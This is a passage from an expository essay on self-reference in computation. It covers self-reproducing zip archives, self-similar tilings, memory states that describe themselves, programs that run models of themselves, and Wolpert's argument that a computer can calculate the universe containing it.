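A zip archive stores files in compressed form, and an unpacking program rebuilds them. The programmer Russ Cox published an archive that unpacks to an exact copy of itself, and explained how it works in *Zip Files All The Way Down* (2010), a post on his blog research!rsc. The archive is only 440 bytes long, as the blog post *The infinitely large .zip file* notes. (A byte is the space that one ordinary character takes up.)

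Compressed data is a list of two kinds of instructions. A *literal* instruction tells the unpacker to write the next few bytes unchanged. A *repeat* instruction tells it to go back a certain distance in its output and copy a certain number of bytes from there. For example, "abracadabra" can be stored as the literal "abracad" followed by "go back 7 and copy 4".

These instructions take no input and do no arithmetic, so Kleene's theorem doesn't help us find a list of them that writes itself. A literal instruction is longer than the text it writes, just as the nested `print` instructions were always longer than their output. But a repeat instruction can write many more bytes than it takes up, so a list that uses both kinds can be the same length as its output.

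In Cox's notation, `L4` means "write the next four bytes as they stand" and `R4` means "write the last four bytes again". Each instruction takes up one byte, and `L0` writes nothing. This 20-byte list writes itself:

| Bytes read | Bytes written | Total read | Total written |
|---|---|---|---|
| `L0 L0 L0` | nothing | 3 | 0 |
| `L4 L0 L0 L0 L4` | `L0 L0 L0 L4` | 8 | 4 |
| `R4` | `L0 L0 L0 L4` | 9 | 8 |
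| `L4 R4 L4 R4 L4` | `R4 L4 R4 L4` | 14 | 12 |
| `R4` | `R4 L4 R4 L4` | 15 | 16 |
| `L4 L0 L0 L0 L0` | `L0 L0 L0 L0` | 20 | 20 |

The two left-hand columns, read from top to bottom, contain the same 20 bytes. The output lags behind the input until the last `R4` puts it one byte ahead, and the final instruction makes them equal in length. The key stretch is `L4 R4 L4 R4 L4 R4`, whose six bytes output eight, the stretch itself with an extra byte at each end. This list is so repetitive that copying one piece produces the next, whereas a Python quine computes its text by filling a gap. David Wagner, a reader of Cox's post, later ran a computer search and reported that the shortest possible list of this kind has 16 bytes.

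A real archive also has a header and a trailer, which record details such as the file's name and size. Cox therefore extended the list of instructions so that it writes any chosen opening, then itself, then any chosen ending. Each instruction takes five bytes in the zip format, which limits the opening and the ending to 59 bytes each. Van Mello and Audenaert (2024), in *A Generator for Recursive Zip Files*, note that the archive's own header and trailer barely fit. They found a way around the limit that lets the archive carry other files too.

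The archive's checksum caused a further difficulty. The unpacker computes this 32-bit number from the unpacked data to detect damage. Because the unpacked data is the archive itself, checksum included, correcting the checksum changes the value it ought to have. Cox had a program try the roughly four billion possible values until one worked, though Van Mello and Audenaert note that some archives may have no such value. One of Cox's readers, who signed as Misi, instead set the checksum to 0, left four bytes elsewhere in the file free, and worked out which four bytes would make 0 correct.

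Unpacking the archive produces an identical archive, and this can be repeated for as long as anyone likes. The file contains only instructions for writing its own 440 bytes, not a smaller archive. If each copy replaces the one before, the disk never needs room for more than a copy or two. The unpacking can go on without end, but only while a person or program keeps doing it.

Some software keeps unpacking an archive that contains a copy of itself. One reader of the post stopped his computer after it had unpacked the file 963 times and used 3.8 megabytes, or about 4 kilobytes per copy, presumably because the disk reserved a whole block for each small file. Another reader had emailed the archive to colleagues and blamed it when the mail servers crashed a week later. He said the servers' virus scanner had opened one layer after another until the disk was full.

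Archives can also contain themselves indirectly. Van Mello and Audenaert describe pairs in which each archive contains the other. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, suggested to Cox an archive that contains a slightly larger copy of itself. Misi built a compressed file with a 32-byte stretch that doubles at every unpacking, and calculated that the stretch would reach 4 gigabytes after 27 rounds. Overwriting old copies of such a file doesn't keep the disk from filling up, because each unpacking produces a longer file.

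### Blocks of tiles that act as tiles

Peirce's country has to be infinitely divisible, and an archive's copies appear one at a time. A tiling can contain every level at once with a finite set of rules.

A tile is a unit square with a colour on each side. A tile set is a finite list of tile types, with as many copies of each as we like. A tiling covers an infinite floor with them, without turning any tile, so that touching sides always have the same colour. A tiling repeats if we can shift it by some distance and get the same pattern. Robert Berger proved in the 1960s that some tile sets can cover the floor, but only with patterns that never repeat.

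Durand, Romashchenko and Shen (2008), in *Fixed Point and Aperiodic Tilings*, gave a new proof based on Kleene's construction instead of geometry. Durand, Romashchenko and Shen (2009), in *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications*, developed it at greater length. They group the tiles into square blocks, N tiles wide, and treat each block as one large tile. Each side of a block shows a row of N colours, which counts as a single colour. The number N is the *zoom factor*. A tile set *simulates* another set if it meets three conditions:

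1. Each tile type in the other set has a block of its own.
2. Two blocks fit together exactly when the tiles they stand for fit together.
3. There is exactly one way to cut any tiling into these blocks.

A tile set that simulates itself is called *self-similar*. The third condition rules out trivial cases, such as a set with a single tile that is white on all sides. Blocks of this tile are also white on all sides and fit together as the tile does, but the tiling could be cut into blocks starting anywhere.

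A self-similar set never produces a repeating pattern. Suppose that N is 1,000 and that shifting a tiling 7,000,000 tiles to the east changes nothing. There is only one way to cut the tiling into blocks, so the shift moves every cut onto a cut, and the distance must be a whole number of blocks. Here it is 7,000 blocks. The blocks behave like tiles of the same set, so they form a tiling that a shift of 7,000 leaves unchanged. Grouping again leaves a shift of 7, which is not a multiple of 1,000, and this contradicts the third condition. Every other nonzero distance fails in the same way, because only 0 can be divided by 1,000 repeatedly without a remainder.

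Such a set can also cover the floor. We can replace a tile by its block, then replace every tile in that block by its own block, and so on, which gives correctly tiled squares of any size. Infinitely many of these squares must have the same tiles near their centres, because there are only finitely many possible arrangements. Infinitely many of those also match on a larger area, and so on. Together, these matching areas cover the whole floor. We still need to find a set that simulates itself.

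### A program that checks its own text

Durand and colleagues make tiles form blocks by writing each tile's position within its block into its colours. A tile for column 5 then fits only to the left of a tile for column 6, and column 0 follows column N − 1.

Bits (0s and 1s) in the middle of each side of a block encode the colour of that side as a whole. Tiles in fixed positions act as wires that carry these bits to the centre, where other tiles record the run of a Turing machine, with one row for each moment and time going upwards. Each row follows from the row below by rules that involve only neighbouring cells, so matching colours can enforce them. The machine checks whether the set we want to simulate has a tile with these four colours. If it has none, the block cannot be completed.

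With a suitable program, this method can simulate any tile set. The machine is an interpreter that runs a program stored in the bottom row of the computing area, one bit per tile. Those bits travel up the columns unchanged. Only the bottom-row tiles depend on the program.

For a tile set to simulate itself, the program must check whether the block matches one of the tiles it is built from. Writing this program seems to require already knowing it, because the program has to check the bottom-row tiles, and those tiles contain its text.

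Most of the program is easy to write, because the rules for positions, wires and the interpreter are the same for every program. If the program contained only these rules, ordinary blocks would work correctly, but blocks made of blocks would run an arbitrary program, so the structure would be lost at the level above them.

Durand and Romashchenko (2019), in *The expressiveness of quasiperiodic and minimal shifts of finite type*, spell out the missing step. If a block stands for a bottom-row tile in column *j*, the program moves to column *j* of its own tape, reads the bit there, and checks that the block displays the same bit. We can write this instruction without knowing whether the bit is 0 or 1, so there is "no chicken-and-egg paradox". Once all the instructions are written, their text is a definite string of bits, which determines the missing tiles.

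A quine has to rebuild its text, but this program can read its text from the block's own tiles instead of a separate source file. Each block that stands for a bottom-row tile checks a single bit, and a row of such blocks makes up one copy of the program at the next level. If the program has 10,000 bits, that copy is a row of 10,000 blocks, each of which also has all 10,000 bits in its own tiles.

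The check has to fit inside the block. Describing a tile takes about 2 log<sub>2</sub> N bits, mostly for its position, and the program works with these short descriptions rather than a list of all the tiles. Durand and Romashchenko estimate that a computing area (log<sub>2</sub> N)<sup>3</sup> tiles wide is enough when N is large. If N is 2<sup>20</sup>, about a million, the area is 8,000 tiles wide. The resulting tile set is enormous, and Durand and colleagues say they cannot write down an example of reasonable size. They credit Nicolas Ollinger with explicitly designing a self-similar set of only 104 tiles.

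With the larger set, we can change what the blocks do by changing the program. In one variation, the zoom factor grows from level to level and each block stores its level number. Larger blocks have room for longer computations, so we can make each level run some other program for longer than the level below, and forbid any block in which that program stops. The tiles then cover the floor if and only if that program runs for ever. No procedure can decide for every program whether it runs for ever, so none can decide for every tile set whether it covers the floor. Berger had already proved this, using his own tile set.

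Each new use of the method needed changes to the construction, which made the method hard to state as a single theorem. Callard, Guillon and colleagues (2026), in *Pimp my fixpoint*, prove a general result that covers the earlier uses. The result even allows a zoom factor of 2 at infinitely many levels. Blocks at those levels have no room for a computation, so the proof places the computation in smaller blocks at lower levels.

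### Why the floor has to be infinite

Royce's maps need infinitely fine ground because they shrink, whereas the blocks of tiles grow with each level, so infinitely many levels need an infinite floor. A block of level *n* is N<sup>*n*</sup> tiles wide. If N is 2<sup>20</sup> and the tiles are 1 mm wide, the first-level blocks are about 1 km wide and the second-level blocks about 1.1 million km, nearly three times the distance to the Moon.

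We cannot avoid the problem with a self-similar set by joining the opposite edges of a finite rectangular floor, as if it covered the surface of a ring doughnut. If the tiles matched across the joins, we could lay copies of the rectangle side by side and cover an infinite floor with a repeating pattern, which such a set never allows.

The infinite floor holds every level at once, but a block's colours are only a very short summary of what the block contains. In the example, about 40 bits describe a position in a block of about a trillion tiles. Only the program, which is fixed in advance, is copied exactly at every level.

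Local rules cannot do the same for arbitrary contents. Callard and colleagues give the example of a floor of 0s and 1s whose left half can be anything and whose right half must mirror it. No finite tile set can enforce this, even if the tiles carry extra colours. Suppose there are 1,000 types of tile. A square of 100 by 100 cells can hold 2<sup>10,000</sup> different patterns of 0s and 1s, or about 10<sup>3,010</sup>. The tiles along its edge have at most 1,000<sup>400</sup> = 10<sup>1,200</sup> arrangements, so two different patterns must have the same tiles along the edge. We can swap one for the other without causing a mismatch between neighbouring tiles, but the mirror image on the other side is then wrong.

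### A finite rule and a finite object

In each case, something finite determines every level, but reaching a given level takes more and more of something else:

| Case | Finite part | What level *n* requires |
|---|---|---|
| Map at 1:10 | The scale and the map's position | A map 10<sup>*n*</sup> times narrower than the country |
| Archive | 440 bytes | *n* rounds of unpacking |
| Self-similar tiles | The list of tile types | A block N<sup>*n*</sup> tiles wide |

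A rule can determine a level that does not exist. The scale and the starting distance fix exactly where each map would be, even one too small to draw. If the first map's edge is 300 km from the coast, the 20th map would begin at 333.333… km, with 17 threes after the decimal point. It would be 10<sup>−14</sup> metres wide, about the width of a large atomic nucleus.

The regress argument is right that no finite object can hold every level as a separate part, because it would need infinitely many parts. The archive is finite because all its levels are the same 440 bytes, and the tile set is finite because it contains only rules for constructing blocks. The tiling does contain every level as a separate layer of blocks, but it is infinite.

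## Describing a system's present state

A quine's text stays the same throughout its run, but the configuration of the computer that runs it changes at every step. Turing (1936) named the two separately in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A machine's *standard description* lists its rules in a code of seven symbols. Its *complete configuration* consists of all the symbols on the tape, the square the machine is reading, and the machine's internal condition.

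One of Turing's example machines prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. Its standard description stays the same 47 symbols, but its tape holds 500 digits after 1,000 steps and 500,000 after a million, so writing out its configuration takes more and more symbols.

*On the Universality of Memcomputing Machines* (2017) defines a machine's full state as whatever determines all its later states. For a Turing machine, this is its internal condition, the position of its head and the contents of its tape. A Turing machine with 10 internal conditions and a tape of 1,000 squares, each holding 0 or 1, has one set of rules and 10 × 1,000 × 2<sup>1,000</sup> possible states. Kleene's theorem lets such a machine obtain a description of its own rules. To describe its present state, the machine would also have to record which of the possible states it is in, and that record would itself be part of the state.

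### The quine's memory during its run

The two-line quine fills memory as it runs, in the same way as the program that prints 87. Memory holds 40 characters at the start, 60 once the first line has stored `s`, and 100 once the second line has built the output but not yet printed it. These counts leave out the marker for the next line and anything else Python stores there.

At that moment memory contains an exact copy of the program's text, but no record that `s` has a value, that the copy exists, or that the lower line is running. An extra instruction could copy all 100 characters to an unused part of memory. Memory would then hold at least 200 characters, and the copy would show memory only as it was before the copy was made. Copying everything again would bring the total to at least 400. A literal record is as long as what it records, so it cannot cover the whole of a memory that also contains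 anything else.

Writing a record changes the memory, but a program can sometimes allow for the change. Suppose memory holds 60 characters and the program adds a note of the total. The note "60" would be wrong, because adding it brings the total to 62, but the note "62" would be right. With 98 characters in memory, the correct note is "101". So a note can be true of a memory that includes it, as long as the note is shorter than the memory. These examples don't show whether a short note could ever specify *everything* in the memory.

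### Counting the states that describe themselves

A memory has *n* one-bit cells, and its state is the contents of all of them. A record occupies *m* of the cells, and a fixed rule decodes any *m* bits into a state. A state describes itself completely if the rule decodes its record into that same state, including the record.

For example, suppose the memory has four cells, the first two hold the record, and the rule is "write the record twice". The states 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111 describe themselves. The state 0110 does not, because its record is 01, which the rule turns into 0101. The other eleven states fail in the same way.

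No rule can produce more than four self-describing states here. There are only 2<sup>*m*</sup> possible records and the rule turns each into one state, so at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> of the 2<sup>*n*</sup> states can describe themselves. If *n* is 1,000 and *m* is 900, that is at most one state in 2<sup>100</sup> (about 10<sup>30</sup>). A computer that tried a billion random states a second would take about 40 trillion years on average to find one.

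The rule has to be the same for every state. Otherwise, for any given state, we could adopt the rule "whatever the record is, the memory looks like this", and the record would not need to contain anything. The limit stays very small if we allow some choice. If we may choose among 1,000 rules, it rises from one state in 2<sup>100</sup> to about one in 2<sup>90</sup>. If the record may be any 900 neighbouring cells, there are 101 places for it, and the limit is still below one in 2<sup>93</sup>.

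The limit no longer applies if the record may be *any* 900 of the 1,000 cells. Almost every state has at least 100 cells that contain 0, so we can leave out 100 of those and use the rule "every cell outside the record contains 0". But to apply this rule, a reader has to know which cells we left out, and listing them would take several hundred bits.

Even with *m* equal to 999, at least half of all states do not describe themselves. No device can therefore contain a complete self-description in every possible state, but a device can use only states that contain one. Memory with parity checking stores a ninth bit with every eight, chosen so that the nine contain an even number of 1s. As long as nothing is damaged, any eight of the bits determine all nine. A device with 1,000 cells could also keep the same 500 bits in both halves of its memory, so that each half always described the whole.

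Such a device loses capacity by describing itself. The one with two identical halves has 1,000 cells but uses only 2<sup>500</sup> states, as many as a memory of 500 cells. In general, if *m* cells always determine the rest, the device can distinguish at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> situations, and the remaining cells only protect against damage. In a related result from physics, Breuer (1995) showed in *The impossibility of accurate state self-measurements* that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer.

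### Regular states

States that describe themselves are rare and highly regular. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. If *m* bits of an *n*-bit state determine the whole, a program containing those bits and the decoding rule can print it. The state's complexity is therefore at most *m* plus the length of the rule, and the state is compressible if this is much less than *n*. A memory filled by 1,000 coin tosses is almost certainly not compressible by more than 100 bits, because it has 2<sup>1000</sup> possible states and there are fewer than 2<sup>900</sup> programs shorter than 900 bits.

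Regularity alone does not make a memory describe itself. A memory full of 1s is extremely regular, but it does not describe itself under the rule "the record, followed by zeros".

Some machines are designed to reach a state that describes itself. The University of Waterloo course notes *Recursion Theorem* use Kleene's theorem to derive a Turing machine that starts with a blank tape and halts with its own description on it. If we adopt the rule that the tape belongs to the machine it describes, and that this machine has just halted with its head in a fixed place, then the tape determines the entire final configuration, including its own contents.

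The machine's earlier configurations do not have this property. Lawrence University's *A machine that prints its own description* uses the same two routines, A and B, as the Swarthmore machine, so halfway through the run the tape holds only the description of B. Our rule would assign that tape to B alone, which is the wrong machine.

A machine cannot in general find out how short a record of itself could be. Fenner (2024), in *Notes on Self-Reference in Computation*, proves a result of this kind for programs, using Kleene's theorem. Suppose some procedure could turn any program into the shortest one that accepts the same inputs. We could then write a program R that does the following:

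1. Obtain R's own text and measure it.
2. Apply the procedure to one program after another until it gives a result M that is longer than R.
3. Do whatever M does.

R accepts the same inputs as M and is shorter, so M was not the shortest. Fenner sets as an exercise the stronger result that no procedure can always get within the square of the shortest length. The same argument works for printed strings, so no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, including the strings that make up a machine's own memory.

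### Starting states and past states

The recursion theorem does let a program describe its *starting* configuration, which consists of its text, its input and a marker at the first line. Let *p* be a program that, given (*y*, *x*), writes out *y*, then *x*, then "about to carry out the first line". By the theorem, there is a program *e* that, given *x*, does what *p* does on (*e*, *x*), so *e* writes out its own starting configuration. But *e* has to work out its own text first, as Fenner points out, so it has already left that configuration by the time the description is ready.

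The starting configuration determines every later one. For the four-line program that counts down from its input, the program's text, the input 3,000 and the number 5,000 are enough to work out that after 5,000 steps the machine is about to carry out line 3, with *n* equal to 1,334. To give a program access to its past, let *p* on (*y*, (*x*, *t*)) use an interpreter to run the first *t* steps of *y* on (*x*, *t*) in spare memory and then write out the resulting configuration. The theorem then supplies a program *e* that can reconstruct any configuration it has already passed through, if it has enough time and spare memory.

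A machine could also keep a log as it runs. Turing sketched a machine that writes down the successive complete configurations of another machine, and developed his universal machine from it. For the countdown from 3,000, a full log would have 9,002 entries. Reconstruction needs only the text, the input and the step number, but it has to repeat the computation.

These three items also completely describe the *present* state in compressed form. Suppose a computer's memory starts out blank except for 1,000 bits of program text and input, which the program never overwrites, and a 64-bit counter that goes up at every step. At any moment these 1,064 bits determine everything else in memory, even if that is a billion bits. The counting argument still holds, because a computer that starts like this can reach at most 2<sup>1,064</sup> states. The three items are enough only if the computer receives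 no outside input during the run. If a user types something, the record must also include the keystrokes and their timing.

The present state is nevertheless harder to learn than a past one, because the machine must unpack a compressed description before it can make much use of it. Suppose the program needs to know how many 1s are in memory. It can read the counter, rerun that many steps in spare memory and count the 1s there. By then the counter has advanced and the spare memory is no longer blank, so the answer is correct for the moment the program read the counter. The philosopher Karl Popper used a lag of this kind to argue that no machine can have complete and up-to-date information about itself.

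The Waterloo machine avoids the lag because its record describes the state the machine will be in when it finishes writing. Its designer could arrange this because the rule can work out the entire final configuration from the tape.

### Records that are late or leave something out

A hibernating laptop saves a record of its memory, switches off, and later resumes from the record. On Linux, according to the kernel documentation's *System Sleep States*, the kernel (the core of the operating system) stops all activity, creates an image of memory, and has it saved to permanent storage. *Linux Hibernation Documentation* (2022) explains that other programs must pause because any changes they made to files in the meantime would be lost, and the restored memory might no longer match the disk.

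A hibernation image also takes up memory, so creating one requires about half the memory to be free. Restoring it sets a similar limit, because the kernel cannot load the image directly into its original location while running there. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the kernel loads the image into unused memory and then copies it back in one go, so the image can be at most half the size of memory. The image escapes the regress because it covers only the memory in use before it existed.

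The image captures the computer's state while the image is being created. After a restart, restoring the image returns the computer to the point where the instruction to create it is about to finish. The program that gave the instruction then needs a way to determine whether to save the image or carry on working. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the instruction gives the value 1 if it has just created an image and 0 if the kernel has just restored one. This value has to come from outside the image, because the image is the same in both cases.

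Turing described a way to record a calculation's present state without copying the tape. A person working through a long calculation on paper can stop at any point and leave a note on how to continue. In a passage that *Hypercomputation* (2012) quotes, he observes that the note and the symbols on the tape completely determine how far the calculation has got. The note replaces only the person's state of mind. The tape stays in place and can serve as its own record, like the stored string of a quine.

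Summaries of the present state can be up to date, as the note "62" was, but some have no correct value. Suppose one cell must contain 1 if the whole memory, including that cell, has an even number of 1s, and 0 if it has an odd number. If the other cells contain four 1s, writing 1 brings the total to five, which is odd, and writing 0 leaves it at four, which is even, so both values are wrong. If the other cells contain five 1s, both values are correct.

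The trouble goes away if the cell describes only the other cells, storing 1 if they contain an odd number of 1s and 0 if they contain an even number. Parity memory sets its ninth bit this way. The ninth bit does not count itself, but the number of 1s in all nine bits is always even, so there is no need to record whether it is odd or even.

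## Running a model of oneself

The program that prints 87 only counts the characters of its text. A program can also run its own text, and then the regress returns as an endless series of runs instead of an endless series of parts. Python's `exec` instruction runs a text as a program, so we only have to change the last line of the three-line program and its copy in the stored string:

```
y = "e = 'y = %r\\n%s' % (y, y)\nexec(e)"
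e = 'y = %r\n%s' % (y, y)
exec(e)
```

The first two lines rebuild the program's text, and the last line runs it. The new run does the same, and so on. Each run can end only after the next one has ended, so none ever does. In practice, Python keeps a record of every unfinished run and, with its default settings, stops with an error after at most about a thousand runs.

A short calculation shows that the program cannot finish. Suppose that it takes T steps, of which it spends *c* on rebuilding the text. It then runs the same program from the same starting point, which takes another T steps. So

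T = T + *c*,

and no finite number satisfies this. The failed quine had the same problem with L = L + 9, and the successful one solved it by computing part of its text instead of storing it. Step-by-step simulation has no such shortcut. A program might find out what it will do by some quicker method, but then it is predicting itself without simulating itself.

Jones reaches the same result from Kleene's theorem. If *p* is the interpreter U, the theorem gives a program *e* for which *e* on *x* equals U(*e*, *x*). But U(*e*, *x*) is by definition the result of running *e* on *x*, so every program meets this condition and we learn nothing about *e* from it. The program that Kleene's proof constructs runs forever.

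### Runs that end

A program can safely run itself if each run gets a smaller input than the one before and the smallest input needs no further run. This is ordinary recursion. On input 5, for example, the factorial program ends after six runs.

A program that runs a model of itself can still be very slow. Jones describes experiments from 1989 in which he and three colleagues built the factorial program by Kleene's method and found that its running time grew exponentially. When given 5, the program uses an interpreter to run itself on 4. That run uses another interpreter to run the program on 3, so the outer interpreter has to interpret the inner one. If an interpreter needs ten steps to carry out one step of another program, a single step of the run on 0 takes 10<sup>5</sup>, or 100,000, steps of the computer.

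Ten is an example, and the real figure depends on the machine. Turing's universal machine, the first interpreter, has no fixed figure. It stores the program and the data in different places on one tape and has to move back and forth between them, so each simulated step takes longer as the data grow.

Jones and his colleagues solved the problem by changing the language. They added a symbol that stands for the text of the running program, and an instruction for running any given program. The interpreter already running carries out this instruction itself, so interpreters never run inside one another. The factorial program then took time proportional to its input, but every program in the language had to go through the interpreter. Python's `exec` works in a similar way, which is why the endless program at the start of this section does not get slower as it goes deeper.

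A limit on the number of steps also ends a self-simulation. Suppose that a computer stops after a million steps, that its program does nothing but simulate itself, and that each level runs ten times slower than the one above it:

| Run | Steps it completes |
|---|---|
| The computer itself | 1,000,000 |
| Simulation | 100,000 |
| Simulation in the simulation | 10,000 |
| Next level | 1,000 |
| Next level | 100 |
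| Next level | 10 |
| Next level | 1 |

If each level of simulation runs ten times slower than the one above it, a million steps are enough for six levels, and a seventh would not complete a single step. The maps in the country 1,000 km wide reached a similar limit when the ninth map was a single dot. Running the computer a thousand times longer adds only three levels. If each level instead added a fixed 1,000 steps, as it roughly does when interpreters do not run inside one another, a million steps would be enough for about 1,000 levels.

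In either case the simulation lags behind. When the computer has completed its millionth step, the model of it in the table has reached step 100,000, and the model inside that has reached step 10,000. *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain* (2026) generalises the point to any device with limited resources, including a circuit of fixed depth. If simulation always takes extra resources, the device cannot simulate itself within its own limit.

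### Languages that cannot run their own programs

Describing oneself requires much less than this. Kleene's proof uses no interpreter, and Jones carries it out in TINY, a very small language that Guillaume Bonfante and Benjamin Greenbaum devised. TINY has no loops or tests, and its programs can only store values, split a piece of data in two and join two pieces into one.

A TINY program can therefore construct its own text, but no TINY program can run all the others. Every TINY program takes a fixed number of steps, whatever its input. An interpreter with 50 instructions could not run a program that performs 1,000 joins one after another.

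The *primitive recursive functions* are a much richer example. A program for one of them may use loops, but it must fix the number of repetitions before each loop starts, so it may "repeat *x* times" but not "repeat until you find one". Addition, powers, factorials and the test for prime numbers are all primitive recursive. The search for a square root that ran forever on 10 breaks this rule. Every program that obeys the rule eventually stops.

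A version of the recursion theorem holds for these programs. The function s copies texts and puts one of them in quotation marks, which takes a loop over a known number of characters. If *p* obeys the rule, so does *q*, which computes s(*y*, *y*) and then does what *p* does, and so does the finished program *e* = s(*q*, *q*). These programs therefore include quines and programs that measure or search their own text.

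They have no interpreter of their own, however. To see why, suppose that we number all the programs that take one input. The list might begin like this:

| Program | On 0 | On 1 | On 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: always answer 5 | **5** | 5 | 5 |
| 1: double the input | 0 | **2** | 4 |
| 2: square the input | 0 | 1 | **4** |

Adding 1 to each number on the diagonal gives 6, 3 and 5. A function with these values differs from program 0 on input 0, program 1 on input 1 and program 2 on input 2. If we continue in the same way, we get a function that differs from every program on the list.

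Suppose some primitive recursive function U(*e*, *x*) gave the output of program *e* on input *x*. Then U(*x*, *x*) + 1 would also be primitive recursive, because it only uses U once and adds 1. It would therefore be on the list, say as program 50. On input 50, this program outputs U(50, 50) + 1. But U(50, 50) is the output of program 50 on input 50, so a number would equal itself plus 1. Therefore, no primitive recursive function can be U.

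Python does have an interpreter written in Python, and the same argument doesn't rule it out. Let program 50 be the Python program for U(*x*, *x*) + 1. On input 50 it has to run program 50 on input 50, which has to run program 50 on input 50, and so on. It never produces a number, so no number has to equal itself plus 1. A general-purpose language can have an interpreter written in itself only because some of its programs run forever, including any program that runs itself on its own input.

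Programs with bounded loops can still simulate their own opening steps. They can obtain their own text, and computing a machine's next step from its configuration is simple, so a loop can repeat it 1,000 or *x* times. They cannot always follow a program to its end, because that would require a loop with no limit set in advance.

### A computer that calculates its own universe

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute used the recursion theorem to show that, under certain assumptions, a computer can work out the state of a universe that contains it. He was studying the simulation hypothesis, the idea that our universe is a program running on somebody's computer. He presented the result in a 2024 preprint, *Implications of computer science theory for the simulation hypothesis*, which he last revised in March 2026. The *Journal of Physics: Complexity* published it in November 2025 as *What computer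 science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*.

Wolpert divides a universe into a computer and its surroundings. Time passes in separate ticks, and the state at the start determines every later state. He makes two assumptions:

1. **The universe is computable.** Some program can work out its state at any time from its state at the start.
2. **The universe contains a general-purpose computer.** With a suitable starting state, the computer can run any program. For self-simulation, Wolpert also requires that it starts with only the program and then reads its input from the surroundings.

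These assumptions give what he calls the self-simulation lemma. For every time *t*, there is a program that makes the computer eventually halt with a full description of the universe at time *t*, including the computer itself. That program works for every starting state of the surroundings.

The proof is short. Let G(*t*, *w*, *n*) be the state of the universe at time *t* if the surroundings start in state *w* and the computer starts with program *n*. By the first assumption, G is computable. Choose a time, such as 1,000, and let *p* on (*y*, *w*) be G(1,000, *w*, *y*). By the recursion theorem, there is a program *e* such that

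*e* on *w* = G(1,000, *w*, *e*).

By the second assumption, the computer can start with *e* and read in *w*. When it halts, it holds the state at time 1,000 of a universe whose computer started with *e* and whose surroundings started in *w*, which is its own universe.

Wolpert also gives reasons why this might seem impossible. One is that the computer is only part of the universe, so it would need more power than it has to simulate itself and everything else at once. He compares this with the old argument that no machine can copy itself, which von Neumann's design refuted.

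Another objection is that, to simulate its own universe, the computer must start with a program that contains a correct description of itself. This requirement is an equation with the program on both sides, and it might have no solution, or one that nobody could compute. The recursion theorem guarantees a solution and a way to construct it. The solution, *e*, works for all states of the surroundings, not only for one starting state of the universe.

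The last objection is the regress itself. A computer that simulates its universe simulates a computer that simulates its universe, and so on, so it seems the first computer could never finish. Wolpert answers that the computer finishes later than the time it describes. A program that computes the state of the universe at time 1,000 has to simulate its own operation only up to time 1,000, when it is still in the middle of the calculation.

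He contrasts this with giving an interpreter its own text. If we give U the text of U and an input *w*, it simulates U running on *w*. But its actual input is the pair, so the run it simulates is not its own. To simulate its own run, it would need an infinitely long input in which its own text repeated forever. The program *e* avoids this because it constructs its text instead of receiving it.

Wolpert proved that the delay is unavoidable if the surroundings have more than one possible state. Suppose that the computer had finished its description of time *t* by time *t*. Its memory no longer changes after it halts, so at time *t* the memory would hold a description of both the surroundings and the whole memory. In Wolpert's code, that description is longer than the memory, so the memory would be longer than itself. The proof depends on this code and rules out only records that spell out the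 memory in full. The Waterloo machine halts with a record of its final configuration because it uses a rule that lets a short record stand for the rest.

The completion time need not increase with *t*. Each *t* has its own program, so the calculation for time 1,001 might finish before the one for time 1,000, though each must finish after the time it describes. Wolpert left open how long the delay has to be and how much work it takes to find the program *e*.

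### What the computer has to do

The lemma requires only that the computer end up with the right description, and Wolpert shows that it can do so with little simulation. It could stay blank until time *t* and then copy the state of its surroundings. He calls this cheating and rules it out by shielding the computer from its surroundings after an early moment.

A shielded computer can still copy the starting state of its surroundings into memory, idle by counting up to *t*, and only then calculate what the surroundings were like at *t*. It can easily describe itself at *t*, because it was only counting.

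Wolpert then improves this method so that the computer is always at work. Let *w*<sub>0</sub> be the starting state of the surroundings and let *r* be everything about the computer except its memory, such as its position in the program. With made-up times, the run could go like this:

| Time | Memory holds | What this describes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | *w*<sub>0</sub> | The surroundings at time 0 |
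| 50 | *w*<sub>0</sub>, *r*<sub>10</sub>, *w*<sub>10</sub> | The whole universe at time 10 |
| 130 | *w*<sub>0</sub>, *r*<sub>10</sub>, *w*<sub>10</sub>, *r*<sub>50</sub>, *w*<sub>50</sub> | The whole universe at time 50 |

At time 10 the computer records its own internal state, *r*<sub>10</sub>, and starts calculating the state of its surroundings, *w*<sub>10</sub>. When it finishes at time 50, its memory describes the whole universe at time 10, because the first part of the memory, *w*<sub>0</sub>, is what the memory held at time 10. The computer then does the same for time 50, and can continue until it runs out of room.

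The computer calculates only what happens outside it and keeps a log of its own past. It never has to copy its own memory, since the opening part of that memory serves as a record of the earlier contents. So Wolpert's lemma covers cases where the computer does not simulate itself, in the sense of running a model of itself step by step.

This also bears on his most striking conclusion. If our universe met his assumptions, he argues, we could be running the computer that simulates us, and we would have no way to tell whether we were the people outside it or the people inside. He describes this as an infinite series of nested copies, but a calculation that stops at a given time *t* contains only finitely many. At time *t*, the simulated computer has reached only some earlier time, and the computer simulated inside it an earlier time still. These times are decreasing whole numbers, so the series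 ends, as it did after six levels in the example with a million steps.

### Memory that has to grow

The table also shows that the lemma requires the computer's memory to keep growing, since the memory at time 130 holds everything it held at time 50 and more. Wolpert's surroundings have a fixed, finite number of states, but he assumes that the computer can enlarge its memory by any finite amount as often as necessary. His example is a laptop with such memory. A computer with fixed memory could not do the same in general, because only a small share of its states can be worked out from a shorter record.

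So the lemma is not a counterexample to the regress argument about finite systems. Wolpert's computer uses a finite amount of memory at every moment, but no finite amount is enough for every time *t*. When he sketches how a region of our universe might meet his assumptions, he gives it infinitely many accessible states and an unlimited future, isolates it from everything else, and ignores quantum effects. He claims only that a universe simulating itself involves no contradiction, not that our universe satisfies either assumption.

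Others reach the opposite conclusion from physical limits. Neukart, Indset and colleagues (2022), in *Constraints, observations, and experiments on the simulation hypothesis*, claim that we cannot simulate a universe as large and complex as our own from within it. They consider a computer that is smaller than the universe it simulates and obeys the same laws. As disorder in the universe increases, they argue, an accurate simulation becomes more complex until the computer runs out of capacity. This would eventually stop every simulation within a simulation, unless a programmer outside the chain of simulations intervened.

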